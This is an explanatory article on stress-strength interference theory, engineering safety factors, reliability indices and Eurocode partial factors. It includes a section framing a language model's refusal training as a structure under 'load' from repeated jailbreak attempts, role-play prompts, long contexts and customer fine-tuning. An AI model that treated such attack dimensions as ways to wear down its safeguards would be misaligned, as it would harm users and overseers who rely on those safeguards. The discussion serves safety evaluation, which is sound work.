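# Stress-strength interference theory and the assumptions behind engineering safety factors

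## What a safety factor is and what it would mean for an AI model

A safety factor is the load at which a structure fails divided by the load it has to carry. Engineers have sized bridges, boilers and aircraft with such ratios since the nineteenth century. Stress-strength interference theory, which came later, treats load and strength as quantities that vary and uses the surplus of strength over load to calculate a probability of failure. People who have to judge whether an AI model is safe to release would like it to pass its tests by a comparable margin. Whether a safety factor can provide that margin depends on assumptions that usually hold for steel and concrete, so an engineer can work for years without thinking about them.

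### Load, strength and the surplus between them

A walkway hangs from a roof by a steel rod. The walkway and the people on it pull on the rod with 50 kilonewtons (kN), roughly the weight of five tonnes, and the rod breaks at 100 kN. The load is whatever a structure must withstand, here 50 kN. The strength is the load at which failure begins, here 100 kN. The theory's symbols are S for load (from "stress") and R for strength (from "resistance"). The safety factor is strength divided by load, R/S = 2, and the safety margin is strength minus load, M = R − S = 50 kN. The rod fails when M drops below zero, which is the same as the factor dropping below 1.

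Hansson (2006) points out in *Safe Design* that a factor multiplies and a margin adds, and that some fields prefer margins, as when air traffic control keeps aircraft a minimum distance apart. A thin rod that breaks at 2 kN and carries 1 kN has the same factor of 2 as the walkway rod, but its margin is only 1 kN, about the weight of one heavy adult. "Margin" also has another meaning. In NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022), it is the allowable load divided by the product of expected load and required factor, minus 1. If the rules required a factor of 1.4, the walkway rod would have a NASA margin of 100/70 − 1, or about 0.43. In stress-strength theory, the rod's margin is the difference between its strength and its load, 50 kN.

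Both numbers in the ratio depend on a choice of definition. Steel stretches before it snaps, and NASA counts excessive deformation as failure, along with rupture and collapse. If the rod begins to stretch permanently at 70 kN, its factor against stretching is only 1.4. The 50 kN load could be the average pull or the worst pull that anyone expects. *Interrelation Between Safety Factors and Reliability* (Elishakoff, 2001) calls the ratio of average strength to average load the "central safety factor". Design rules instead prescribe which values to use, and aircraft rules start from the "limit load", the highest load that designers expect in service. A factor of 2 on the average load can therefore give less protection than a factor of 1.5 on the limit load.

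### Where the numbers came from

Builders have added extra strength since antiquity, according to Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors*, but early builders did not use a numerical safety factor. The *Oxford English Dictionary*'s first record of the term comes from an 1858 manual of applied mechanics by the Scottish engineer William Rankine. In the 1860s, the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts in tension.

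For a long time engineers applied the factor through a "working stress". They took the stress (force per unit of cross-section) at which samples of the material broke in a testing machine, divided it by a number that experience had shown to be enough, and kept the calculated stresses in the structure below the result. An old table in the *Machinists' and Draftsmen's Handbook* gives steel a factor of 5 in a building with a steady load, 7 in a bridge and 15 in a rolling mill. Brickwork gets 15 to 40. *Modern Steam Practice*, another old manual, reports that Rankine and others wanted a factor of eight for boilers because steam is a live load. It also reports the objection that wrought iron loses no strength at the temperatures of steam, which is a point about the material rather than the load.

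Elishakoff quotes a textbook that suggests "factor of ignorance" as a better name for the safety factor. He also quotes Alfred Freudenthal, a founder of structural reliability theory, who thought it absurd to refine the analysis of stresses and then compare the result with a working stress that depended on "still more dubious empirical numbers called safety factors". The complaint still applies. *A history of the safety factors* (2011), an article in *The Structural Engineer*, observes that engineers now calculate loads and stresses to 0.01 percent and then add 50 to 100 percent for safety, though modern codes spread the addition over several partial factors, each for one load or one material.

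The safety factor of 1.5 for aircraft became standard without anyone deriving it. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, by Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, traces the American rule back to the early 1920s, when designers used a nominal factor of 2.0. The US Air Corps adopted 1.5 in 1930, at first for tail loads only, and made it a formal design requirement in 1934. By then engineers had noticed that aircraft with an inferred factor of 1.5 were flying safely. The number probably didn't come from the properties of aluminium, as a popular story claims, because the rule for tails was in force before the Air Corps began using the alloy in question. The story relies on the fact that aluminium's breaking strength is about 1.5 times the stress at which it starts to deform permanently.

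The European Union's rules for large aeroplanes (EASA's *CS 25.301 Loads* and the paragraphs that follow it) still require a factor of 1.5 on the limit load, and the structure must hold the resulting "ultimate load" for at least three seconds without failing. Spacecraft often use 1.4. Zipay and colleagues report that this figure came from a study for the booster of the X-20, an early American spaceplane project, and that engineers chose it to save weight. They estimate that lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 cuts an aircraft's structural weight by about 4 percent.

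Other sources use larger factors when engineers know less about the part or its load. Sandia National Laboratories' *Mechanical Specification* sets a factor of 1.5 for metal parts that go through qualification testing and 2.0 for those that do not. For bonded joints, the factors are 1.73 and 2.30, respectively. *What's the Difference Between Failure Theories?*, an article in the trade magazine Machine Design, suggests 1.25 to 2.0 for ductile materials under steady loads with reliable data, and 2.0 to 2.5 when the load is dynamic and confidence is only average.

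An aircraft with a safety factor as high as the one used for brickwork would be too heavy to fly, so its designers have to use a lower factor and know more about the loads and the manufacturing. EASA requires them to check their methods for predicting loads against measurements in flight unless the methods have already proved reliable. NASA's factors apply only when loads are well defined and manufacturing is controlled.

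### What the surplus is for

In the standard accounts that Hansson summarises, a safety factor is meant to cover five things: loads higher than foreseen, material worse than foreseen, an imperfect theory of how the part fails, an unknown way of failing, and human error. The textbook definitions in Elishakoff add inaccurate construction, and JoVE, a publisher of teaching videos, adds future deterioration. For the walkway rod, these could be a crowd that starts to dance, a poor batch of steel, a calculation that ignored some bending, a badly cut thread, or thirty years of rust.

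Not everyone accepts the list. Zipay and colleagues say that the aircraft factor covers loads above the limit load, the extra deflection those loads cause, and parts that are within tolerance but thinner than the analysis assumed. It does not cover mistakes in the analysis. It also does not cover variation in the material, because designers already use strength values with a statistical allowance and apply the factor on top. They regard it as luck if a structure survives a misdrilled hole. *Enhancement of structural safety by safety factors* (2021), a paper from the International Association for Bridge and Structural Engineering, goes further, stating that human error causes the great majority of structural failures and that safety factors do not cover it.

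This disagreement is partly about what the safety factor is meant to cover and partly about what it does cover. The spare 50 kN in the rod protects against rust or a crowd, whatever the designer intended. But if an unusually large crowd uses all of it, none is left for the rust. An aircraft designer can keep nearly the whole factor for overloads because inspection and material testing deal with the other risks, whereas the old factor of 15 for brickwork had to cover everything.

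Aircraft are sometimes overloaded in flight. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747SP fell about 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes and underwent forces of up to five times gravity before its captain regained control. In 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up near Gotemba, Japan, after it met a gust well beyond its design limit. Zipay and colleagues list both among the events that the factor of 1.5 is there for. The factor helps in many such events but cannot help in all of them.

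According to Hansson, one reason engineers who can calculate probabilities still use safety factors is that the theory behind their calculations may be wrong. Statistics can describe variation in loads and materials, but it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the chance that it is itself wrong. A safety factor leaves some room for such errors without anyone having to quantify them.

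### Language models and the case for their safety

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its weights, typically many billions of numbers, determine how it turns input into output. Training sets these numbers by running the model on enormous amounts of text and adjusting the weights slightly after each prediction to make the next one a little better. A prompt is the text that a user or another program gives the finished model. The model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

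Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights of an already trained model. One use is to make a model refuse harmful requests, such as a request for instructions to make a poison. The developer supplies examples and corrections until refusals become likely, so the tendency to refuse is a learned disposition rather than a written rule. Testers commonly measure it by the attack success rate, the share of test requests on which the model does what its safety training should prevent. A model that complies with 3 of 200 test requests has an attack success rate of 1.5 percent.

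Such figures can go into a safety case, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a documented, structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Rail, aerospace and nuclear engineers have long written safety cases. Their systems follow precise specifications and give the same output for the same input, so engineers can make the argument component by component. The argument is harder to make for a language model, because its developers discover what it can do after training, its behaviour varies with the prompt, and fine-tuning can shift its risks. The company that deploys the model also may not control its updates.

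The simplest claim in such a case is that the model cannot cause the harm in question. If it can, the case has to rest on something else, which could be a barrier outside the model or the model's own disposition to refuse. An outside barrier could be a filter that screens requests and answers, or a limit on who gets access. The disposition to refuse matters most where these barriers are weak or missing.

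A margin would be useful here because testers try a finite number of situations, and the public then supplies others, some from people working hard to get past the refusal. If a model refuses all of a thousand test requests, the test shows only that it refused those thousand. Likewise, a day of carrying 50 kN shows only that the walkway rod can carry 50 kN, and the engineer wants to know the load at which it would break.

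### A load and a capacity for a model

In this analogy, the model takes the place of the rod. The load is the situation someone presents to the model, and failure is behaviour that training should prevent. The model's capacity (a better word here than "strength", which suits structures) is how much load it withstands before it fails.

There are several candidates for the quantity that would take the place of kilonewtons:

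- The kind of request: a blunt question, the same question inside a role-play, or an instruction hidden in a document that the model reads.
- The number of attempts that an attacker makes.
- The length of the context, meaning all the text in front of the model when the request arrives, including earlier conversation.
- The size of a change to the weights, for instance through fine-tuning by a customer.

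The arithmetic is easy with any of the countable ones. Suppose a model withstands 200 attempts at a forbidden request, and the provider closes an account after 100. The safety factor is then 2, the same as for the rod.

Safety factors have been extended to new fields before. In 1954 Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, two toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed setting acceptable daily intakes of food additives by taking a dose that did animals no harm and dividing it by 100, as Hansson's *Safety Factors* recounts. The factor of 100 is still widely used. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) explains that this method assumes a smaller dose is never more likely to produce the harmful response than a larger one. Without that assumption, dividing by 100 does not guarantee a lower risk. Structures present a related difficulty. According to teaching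 notes from the University of Western Australia, a single safety factor may be inappropriate when several different loads act on a part at the same time.

For the rod, the ratio of 2 and any probability of failure that an engineer derives from it lean on four assumptions, and a ratio of 2 for a model would lean on the same four:

1. Load lies on one scale, so that a structure which withstands a given load also withstands every smaller one.
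2. The engineer knows the distributions of load and strength, including their tails, the far ends where very high loads and very low strengths lie.
3. Strength declines gradually, so that a small change in conditions cannot use up the whole margin at once.
4. Failure gives warning, in the form of a crack, a sag or a noise, early enough for someone to act on it.

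## How load and strength distributions give a probability of failure

The factor of 2 for the walkway rod came from two fixed numbers, a pull of 50 kN and a strength of 100 kN. In practice, the pull changes with how many people are on the walkway and how they move, and rods cut to the same drawing from the same steel do not all break at the same load. Stress-strength interference theory therefore replaces each number with a distribution, which describes how likely each possible value is, and uses the two distributions to calculate the probability that the load will exceed the strength. The same calculation works for quantities other than forces. *Load–Strength Interference*, a chapter in a reliability textbook, counts a voltage as a load and a melting point as a strength.

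### The interference integral

Suppose the rod can face only three loads, a pull of 40 kN with probability 0.70, 60 kN with probability 0.25 and 80 kN with probability 0.05. Of every 10,000 rods, 1 is too weak for 40 kN, 20 are too weak for 60 kN and 300 are too weak for 80 kN. Multiplying each load's probability by the share of rods too weak for it gives 0.00007, 0.0005 and 0.0015, which add up to a probability of failure of about 0.2 percent. Nearly three quarters of that comes from the 80 kN load, even though it occurs only 5 percent of the time.

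Real loads vary continuously, so the calculation uses very narrow slices of load instead of three values. It needs two functions. The density of the load, f_S(s), is a curve whose area between any two loads is the probability that the load falls between them. The cumulative distribution of strength, F_R(s), is the probability that the rod's strength is s or less. The derivation, which Galambos, in *Load Factor Design of Steel Buildings*, sets out for practising engineers, has four steps:

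1. The load falls in a slice of width ds at the value s with probability f_S(s) ds.
2. The rod is too weak for that load with probability F_R(s).
3. If load and strength are independent, both things happen together with probability f_S(s) F_R(s) ds.
4. Adding up all the slices gives the probability of failure:

P(failure) = ∫ f_S(s) F_R(s) ds

One can get the same answer by starting from the strengths. A rod of strength r fails if the load exceeds r, which has probability 1 − F_S(r). Averaging over all rods gives P(failure) = ∫ f_R(r) [1 − F_S(r)] dr. Auburn University's course notes *Interference Theory for Stress and Strength* use whichever of the two forms has functions that are easier to integrate.

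Alfred Freudenthal, the critic of "dubious" safety factors, applied this approach to structural safety in *The Safety of Structures*, published in the 1940s. Shortly after the Second World War, the American Society of Civil Engineers and its British counterpart each appointed a committee on the subject that included at least one member with a background in aircraft design. Galambos reports that many engineers consider Freudenthal's 1956 paper for the American committee the most basic and definitive one on probabilistic design.

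In the same year the mathematician Zygmunt Birnbaum studied how to estimate P(X < Y) from samples of X and Y when nobody knows the shape of either distribution. The method compares every measured load with every measured strength and calculates the share of pairs in which the strength is greater. It makes few assumptions but needs a lot of data. Neal, Matthews and Vangel, in *Uncertainties in Obtaining High Reliability from Stress-Strength Models*, point out that the method would need about a million pairs to give a reliability (the probability of not failing) of 0.999999. Engineers therefore usually assume a shape for each distribution and fit it to the measurements.

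### Two normal distributions

The most common assumption is that both curves are normal, the familiar symmetrical bell. The integral then has a simple solution, because the difference between two independent normal variables is also normal. The safety margin M = R − S has a mean equal to the mean strength minus the mean load, μ_R − μ_S. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is √(σ_R² + σ_S²), where σ_R and σ_S are the standard deviations of strength and load. Failure means M is below zero. The reliability index β counts how many standard deviations lie between the average margin and zero:

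β = (μ_R − μ_S) / √(σ_R² + σ_S²), and P(failure) = Φ(−β)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution of a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which any statistics program can supply.

Two rods each have a mean strength of 100 kN and carry a mean load of 50 kN. For the first, the standard deviation is 10 kN for strength and 5 kN for load. The margin has a standard deviation of √125, or 11.2 kN, so β is 50/11.2 = 4.47 and the probability of failure is about 4 in a million. For the second rod, the standard deviations are 20 and 15 kN. The margin has a standard deviation of √625 = 25 kN, so β is 2 and the probability of failure is 2.3 percent. Both rods have a safety factor of 2 on the means, but the second is nearly 6,000 times as likely to fail.

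When the second rod fails, the load averages about 71 kN and the strength about 62 kN. Neither value is very unusual, since each is less than two standard deviations from its mean, and neither would cause a failure if the other were average.

One might try to fix the second rod by making it thicker. To see how far that helps, write β in terms of the central safety factor n, the ratio of the two means. Elishakoff and Auburn University both give the formula:

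β = (n − 1) / √(n² V_R² + V_S²)

V_R and V_S are the coefficients of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of strength and load. For the second rod they are 20 percent and 30 percent. If these percentages stay the same as the rod gets thicker, it needs a factor of about 10.4 to match the first rod's β of 4.47. The variation in strength grows with the strength, so most of the added steel offsets that variation.

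Elishakoff shows that β approaches but never exceeds 1/V_R as the safety factor grows. With 20 percent variation in strength, β stays below 5, so no safety factor can bring the probability of failure below about 3 in 10 million. This limit is partly an artefact of the normal curve, which extends below zero. At this level of variation, the curve assigns about 3 rods in 10 million a negative strength, and those rods "fail" under any load. The limit is therefore a reason to doubt that the normal curve describes real steel that far from the mean.

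### Why the overlap is not the probability of failure

Textbooks usually draw the two density curves on one axis, with load on the left and strength on the right. The curves overlap in the middle, which is where the word "interference" comes from. The area of the overlap is not the probability of failure, although it is easily mistaken for it. If the two curves are identical, for example, the area is 1, but a load and a strength drawn from that distribution produce a failure only half the time.

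Let T be the value at which the load and strength curves cross. Neal and colleagues explain that the area of overlap equals the probability that the strength is below T plus the probability that the load is above T. This sum includes cases in which the rod does not fail, because a strength below T causes no failure if the load is lower still, and a load above T causes none if the rod is stronger. It also counts twice the cases in which the strength is below T and the load is above it. Accendo Reliability, a website for reliability engineers, leaves the overlap unshaded in its diagram because shading it would overstate the probability of failure.

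The error can be large. For the second rod, the curves cross at about 73 kN and the overlap is about 15 percent, more than six times the true 2.3 percent. For the first rod, the overlap is about 8 in 10,000, roughly 200 times the true figure. An engineer who used the overlap would err on the safe side but could reject a good design. The overlap overstates the risk by the largest factor for the designs that fail least often.

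### Lognormal distributions

A strength can't be negative, and neither can the weight of a crowd. The lognormal distribution respects this: a quantity is lognormal if its logarithm is normal. It also suits quantities that come from multiplying many small influences together. If R and S are both lognormal, then ln R − ln S is normal, and the rod fails when this difference is below zero. The solution has the same form as before, with a ratio in place of a difference:

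β = ln(R₅₀/S₅₀) / √(ζ_R² + ζ_S²), and P(failure) = Φ(−β)

R₅₀ and S₅₀ are the median strength and median load. ζ_R and ζ_S are the standard deviations of the logarithms of strength and load, and each follows from the corresponding coefficient of variation V through ζ² = ln(1 + V²). In an example from Auburn University, the median strength is 8.1, the median load is 5.5, ζ_R is 0.07 and ζ_S is 0.15. That makes β about 2.34 and the probability of failure just under 1 percent.

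The lognormal form suits the safety factor better than the normal form does, because the ratio of strength to load, R/S, is then also lognormal. Freudenthal argued in *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* that the safety factor is a distribution of this ratio, in which any single value, such as 2, is one point.

Switching from normal to lognormal curves with the same means and standard deviations hardly changes the second rod's probability of failure, which goes from 2.3 to 2.2 percent. But the first rod's falls from about 4 in a million to less than 0.5 in a million. The assumed shape matters most when failures are rarest, because their probability then depends on the tails of the curves.

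### Safety factors as functions of reliability and variation

Designers often start with a target reliability and need the safety factor that achieves it. In a 2001 study for NASA, Elishakoff set out to show that this factor can be calculated for a range of distributions. He begins with a fixed strength and a varying load. If the load is normally distributed, the required factor is 1 + zV_S, where z is the number of standard deviations that matches the target reliability and V_S is the load's coefficient of variation. For a reliability of 0.999999, z is 4.75, so a load with 5 percent variation needs a factor of 1 + 4.75 × 0.05, or about 1.24.

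An exponential load is usually small but occasionally very large, with a probability density that is highest at zero and falls steadily as the load increases. Elishakoff's formula for the required safety factor under this load is ln[1/(1 − reliability)], which gives about 13.8 for the same target. Most of the difference from the normal load's factor comes from the exponential load's greater variation. An exponential load's standard deviation always equals its mean, so its variation is 100 percent, compared with 5 percent for the normal load. If the same shape is shifted and narrowed until its variation is also 5 percent, the required factor falls to about 1.64.

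Shape has a larger effect when the variation is large. A normal load with 100 percent variation would need a factor of 5.75, less than half of the exponential load's 13.8, though such a load would also be negative about one time in six. At the other extreme is a uniform load, which is equally likely to take any value between two limits. With 5 percent variation, it never exceeds its mean by more than 8.7 percent, so a factor of 1.09 rules out failure altogether. (Elishakoff prints 1.26 for this case because of a sign error in his formula.)

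When strength varies too, the larger source of variation tends to determine the probability of failure. Elishakoff and Auburn University both work through a part with a normal strength (mean 100, standard deviation 10) and an exponential load (mean 50). The safety factor is again 2, and the probability of failure is about 14 percent. Auburn University calculates that this falls to 13.5 percent if the strength is fixed at 100, and to about 3 in 10 million if the load is fixed at 50 instead. For this part, a reliable limit on the load would nearly eliminate the risk, while better control of the steel's strength would barely reduce it.

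Elishakoff proposes designing for the same reliability against every way of failing and letting the safety factors differ. If the rod's thread varies more in strength than its shaft, the thread should get the larger factor. A single factor for both would make one of them needlessly strong or the other too weak. He concludes that safety factors and reliability calculations can coexist, with the reliability determining the factor.

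In 1972, Galambos was more cautious about how far the calculation can replace judgment. In his view, using the traditional factor assumes that no part of safety can be quantified statistically, while using a probability of failure alone assumes that all of it can. Engineers can measure how much the yield stress of steel varies, but they may never fully know how much their simplified models of a structure, or the random imperfections in its construction, add to the uncertainty.

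### Repeated loads

The interference integral describes one load on one rod, but a walkway fills up again and again. Suppose it does so n times, each time with a new load from the same distribution. A rod of strength r survives one load with probability F_S(r) and survives n independent loads with probability [F_S(r)]ⁿ. Averaging over all rods gives the reliability after n loads:

R_n = ∫ f_R(r) [F_S(r)]ⁿ dr

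Each load is a new random draw, but a rod keeps its initial strength, so the reliability for n loads is not the single-load reliability raised to the power n. For the second rod, that calculation predicts that 90 percent of such rods would fail within 100 loads, while the integral gives about 28 percent. Weak rods break early, leaving rods that are stronger on average than the original group, so the risk from each further load keeps falling.

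The effect of repeated loading depends on whether load or strength varies more. The British engineer A. D. S. Carter measured this with a ratio he called loading roughness, the standard deviation of the load divided by that of the margin, or σ_S / √(σ_R² + σ_S²). It runs from 0, when the load is constant, to 1, when all the rods are equally strong. In every row of the table below, the mean strength is 100 kN, the mean load is 50 kN and β is 2, so all three designs have the same probability of failure under a single load.

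| Standard deviation of strength (kN) | Standard deviation of load (kN) | Loading roughness | Failure under 1 load | Failure within 100 loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 7 | 0.28 | 2.3% | 9% |
| 20 | 15 | 0.60 | 2.3% | 28% |
| 7 | 24 | 0.96 | 2.3% | 79% |

When roughness is low, the first few loads break the weakest rods, and the risk from each further load drops quickly. In the first row of the table, the 99 loads after the first add only about 7 percentage points to the probability of failure. When roughness is high, the rods have similar strengths, so surviving the first few loads barely changes a rod's chance of surviving the next. A β calculated for a single load doesn't distinguish these cases. A large margin still helps under repeated loading. For example, the first rod, with a β of 4.47 and a roughness of 0.45, has a probability of only about 1 in 8,000 of failing within 100 loads.

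Loads may also arrive at random times. Auburn University gives the example of a dam that can hold back a flood of 20 feet. Floods come on average once every two years, and their heights follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 4 feet. The dam's safety factor against the average flood is therefore 5. The probability that a single flood overwhelms it is e⁻⁵, or 0.67 percent. If floods arrive independently at a constant average rate, the probability of surviving t years is exp(−rtQ), where r is the average number of floods per year and Q is the probability that one flood is too high. The dam has a 3.3 percent probability of failing within 10 years and a 6.5 percent probability within 20. It would have to hold back 27.6 feet to reduce the 20-year probability to 1 percent.

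A probability of failure must therefore be stated for a given period or number of loads, and so must any safety factor derived from it. The formulas above also assume that a load the structure survives does not weaken it. The *Mechanical Design Reliability Monograph*, from NASA's Kennedy Space Center, notes that most examples in reliability work are static and often ignore the cumulative damage from repeated loads.

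### When load and strength depend on each other

Step 3 of the derivation multiplied two probabilities, which is correct only if load and strength are independent. If they are not, the normal solution needs one more term. Let ρ be the correlation between strength and load, a number from −1 to 1. It is positive when stronger rods tend to carry higher loads and negative when weaker ones do. Then:

β = (μ_R − μ_S) / √(σ_R² + σ_S² − 2ρσ_Rσ_S)

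For the second rod, a correlation of −0.5 raises the variance of the margin (the square of its standard deviation) from 625 to 925. β falls from 2 to 1.64, and the probability of failure rises from 2.3 percent to about 5 percent. A correlation of +0.5 lowers the probability to about 0.3 percent. Negative correlation can cause a larger relative increase in the probability of failure for a design that looks safer under independence. For the first rod, the same correlation of −0.5 multiplies the probability by about 20, from 4 to 78 in a million.

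Load and strength can be positively correlated when several members share a load. If a walkway hangs from more rods than it needs, the stiffer rods carry more of the weight, and Elishakoff notes that stiffer members are often stronger too. The correlation is negative when the same cause increases the load and reduces the strength. Heavy rain makes a hillside heavier and weakens its soil. A flood pushes harder on a bridge pier and washes away the ground under its foundation. In a fire, heated beams expand and press against their supports while the steel loses strength.

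Engineers mostly assume independence anyway. The Soviet engineer Rzhanitsyn, whom Elishakoff quotes, wrote that load and strength are uncorrelated in most cases and that any correlation that does exist is difficult to quantify. The assumption is reasonable for the weight of a crowd and the quality of a steel rod, because people do not choose a walkway based on how weak its steel is. It is much less reasonable for a language model when some users search for the prompts it handles worst.

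## How building codes turn a target reliability into safety factors

The interference integral takes one load and one strength, but a roof beam carries its own weight, snow and wind, and its strength depends on its depth and width as well as on the timber. The engineer who designs the beam usually looks up safety factors in a building code rather than calculating a probability of failure. The committee that wrote the code chose those factors so that beams designed with them would rarely fail. To turn that goal into a number such as 1.5, the committee first needs a function that combines all the loads, strengths and dimensions.

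### The limit state function

A limit state function, g(x), is negative exactly when the structure fails, where x stands for all the loads, strengths and dimensions. For the walkway rod, g is the safety margin R − S. Köhler (2021), in *Aspects of Structural Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, also lets the thickness of a steel rod vary. If the steel yields (starts to stretch permanently) at a stress r, and the rod has a cross-sectional area a and carries a load s, then g = r·a − s. "Failure" can also mean that a structure is no longer fit for use. In another of Köhler's examples, a three-metre steel beam may sag by at most 8 mm, so g is 8 mm minus the calculated sag, which is proportional to the load and inversely proportional to the cube of the beam's depth.

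The probability of failure is the total probability of all the combinations that make g negative:

P(failure) = ∫ f(x) dx, over all x with g(x) < 0

Here f(x) is the joint density of all the variables. If R and S are the only variables and they are independent, this is the interference integral again. With more variables, it becomes hard to calculate. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, puts the limit for direct numerical integration at perhaps 7 to 10 variables, and only if g is a simple formula. The alternative is simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for every variable, checks whether g is negative, and repeats until it has counted enough failures. If the probability of failure is 1 in 10,000, it takes about a million draws to estimate it to within 10 percent or so. That takes almost no computing time for R − S, but a great deal if every value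 of g comes from a detailed computer model of a bridge.

### Cornell's index

In 1969 the American engineer Allin Cornell proposed an index equal to the mean of g divided by its standard deviation. It can be calculated without the integral or the full distributions. For g = R − S, this index is the familiar β.

The problem is that the same failure condition can be written in several ways. Take the walkway rod, whose strength R has a mean of 100 kN and a standard deviation of 10 kN, and whose load S has a mean of 50 kN and a standard deviation of 5 kN. The rod fails when the load exceeds the strength, which can be written as R − S < 0, ln(R/S) < 0 or R/S − 1 < 0. The last two functions are curved, so the usual shortcut is to replace them with their tangents at the mean values before calculating the mean and standard deviation.

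| Function g | Mean | Standard deviation | Cornell's index | Implied probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R − S | 50 kN | 11.2 kN | 4.47 | 4 in a million |
| ln(R/S) | 0.693 | 0.141 | 4.90 | 0.5 in a million |
| R/S − 1 | 1 | 0.283 | 3.54 | 200 in a million |

Every row describes the same rod, which fails under the same loads, yet the implied probability varies by a factor of about 400 solely because of the algebra. A code could hardly use such an index as a requirement, since two engineers could follow the rule correctly and disagree about whether the rod passes.

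### The shortest distance to failure

Abraham Hasofer and Niels Lind removed this defect in 1974 by considering only the points where g is zero. All three functions in the table are zero at the same points, where strength equals load.

The distance from the average case to failure is measured in standard deviations, which puts strength R and load S on a common scale. For the rod, u_R = (R − 100)/10 and u_S = (S − 50)/5. In a diagram with these two axes, the origin is the average rod under the average load, and the cases in which strength equals load form a straight line. The reliability index β is the shortest distance from the origin to that line. For this rod it is 4.47, whichever form of g the engineer started with.

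The point on the line closest to the origin is called the "design point". For this rod it lies at u_R = −4 and u_S = 2, where the strength and the load are both 60 kN. Its distance from the origin is √(4² + 2²) = 4.47. On this scale, the normal density falls off equally in all directions from the origin, so the design point is the most likely combination of strength and load on the boundary of failure.

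Dividing the two coordinates by β gives the sensitivity factors, α_R = −0.89 and α_S = 0.45. (Some texts reverse the signs.) Their squares always add to 1. Here they are 0.8 and 0.2, so the strength accounts for 80 percent of the variance of the margin, and reducing variation in the steel's strength would make the rod safer than reducing variation in the crowd load.

Variables that are not normal need a different conversion, which maps each value x to the u with the same cumulative probability, so that Φ(u) = F(x). A strength that 5 percent of rods fall below becomes u = −1.645, whatever the shape of its distribution. If strength and load in the example are both lognormal, β is 4.91. That is close to the 4.90 in the table, but this time the index changed because the engineer assumed different distributions for strength and load.

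### The first-order reliability method

Once g contains products or powers, the boundary of failure is usually curved, and nobody knows in advance where the design point lies. The first-order reliability method (FORM) finds it by repeated correction:

1. Convert all variables to standard normal ones and rewrite g in terms of them.
2. Guess a direction from the origin and a distance β, which together give a trial design point.
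3. Calculate the slope of g with respect to each variable at the trial point. Reverse the signs of the slopes and scale them so that their squares add up to 1. They are the new sensitivity factors and give a new direction.
4. Go from the origin in that direction until g reaches zero. The distance is the new β.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until β stops changing.

The method then treats the boundary as flat at the design point, hence "first-order", and takes Φ(−β) as the probability of failure.

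Köhler works through this for the rod with g = r·a − s. The means and standard deviations are 350 and 35 megapascals (MPa) for the yield stress, 10 and 1 mm² for the cross-section, and 1,500 and 300 newtons for the load. From a starting guess of 3, β moves to 3.672, 3.740 and 3.744, then settles at 3.745, which gives a failure probability of about 9 in 100,000. At the design point, the yield stress is about 276 MPa, the cross-section 7.9 mm² and the load 2,184 newtons, so the most likely failure combines slightly poor steel, a slightly thin rod and a fairly high load. According to Vrouwenvelder, each round takes one evaluation of g plus one for every variable, or about 20 evaluations in total for this rod, compared with about a million for the simulation.

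The saving makes the result somewhat less accurate. The boundary for Köhler's rod is curved, because g multiplies the yield stress by the cross-section. The second-order reliability method corrects for this curvature and gives a probability of failure about a tenth higher, which is too small a difference to justify redesigning the rod. But Vrouwenvelder lists three more serious ways FORM can go wrong. The steps may never settle on an answer. They may settle on a point that is only locally closest, while another part of the boundary is nearer to the origin. Or the boundary may curve so strongly that a flat approximation is inaccurate. An engineer will notice the first problem, but the other two can go unnoticed.

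FORM can also underestimate the probability of failure when a structure can fail in more than one way. If a rod can break at either its shaft or its thread, g is the smaller of two margins and the boundary has a corner. FORM accounts only for the nearer side of that corner. If the two ways of failing are independent and each has a β of 3.8, the true probability of failure is almost twice what FORM gives. If a structure has a hundred independent parts, each with a β of 3.8, and the failure of any one would bring it down, the probability is about 0.7 percent, which corresponds to a β of less than 2.5. Engineers can run FORM for each way of failing and combine the results, but they have to know that there are several. Vrouwenvelder warns that even a smooth g can behave as if it had a corner.

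### From a target to a partial factor

The Eurocodes are European standards for the design of load-bearing structures, and one of them, EN 1990, sets out the safety requirements for all the others. For ordinary buildings it gives a target β of 3.8 over 50 years, which corresponds to a probability of failure of about 7 in 100,000. The target is 4.3 where a failure would have severe consequences and 3.3 where the consequences would be minor.

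A code could simply demand that every engineer run FORM and reach 3.8. To spare them this, it splits the requirement into a part for strength and a part for load. At the design point of a structure that just meets the target, strength and load are equal. For normal variables, the structure therefore meets the target if

μ_R − |α_R| β σ_R ≥ μ_S + |α_S| β σ_S

The left side is the design value of the strength, and the right side is that of the load. The two sides are still linked, because each sensitivity factor depends on the standard deviations of both strength and load. Setting the safety factor for steel would therefore require knowing whether the steel will carry snow or people.

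The Eurocodes avoid this by fixing the sensitivity factors at 0.8 for strength and 0.7 for load, with opposite signs. The squares of these values add up to 1.13 instead of 1, which builds in a small reserve. In one of Köhler's examples, a rod has a strength of 1 kN per square millimetre with 10 percent variation and carries an average load of 1 kN with 34 percent variation. The full calculation gives a cross-section of 2.62 mm², while the fixed values give 2.74 mm², about 5 percent more steel, and a β of 3.98.

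By the same arithmetic, the fixed values meet the target only if the standard deviation of the strength is between about 0.55 and 2.6 times that of the load. If nearly all the variation is in the load, β can fall as low as 0.7 × 3.8 = 2.66. Köhler therefore gives a sensitivity factor of 1 for a dominant variable and reduces the standard values to 40 percent for secondary variables.

A code prescribes a "characteristic value" for each load and strength, rather than a mean and standard deviation. For a strength, this is usually the value that 5 percent of specimens fall below. For a permanent load, it is typically the average, and for wind or snow, it is the value with a 2 percent chance of being exceeded in any one year. A partial factor is the ratio between the characteristic value and the design value.

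For example, suppose a strength is lognormal with 10 percent variation. Its design value lies 0.8 × 3.8 = 3.04 standard deviations below the median, counted on the logarithmic scale, and its characteristic value lies 1.645 below. The partial factor for the material is

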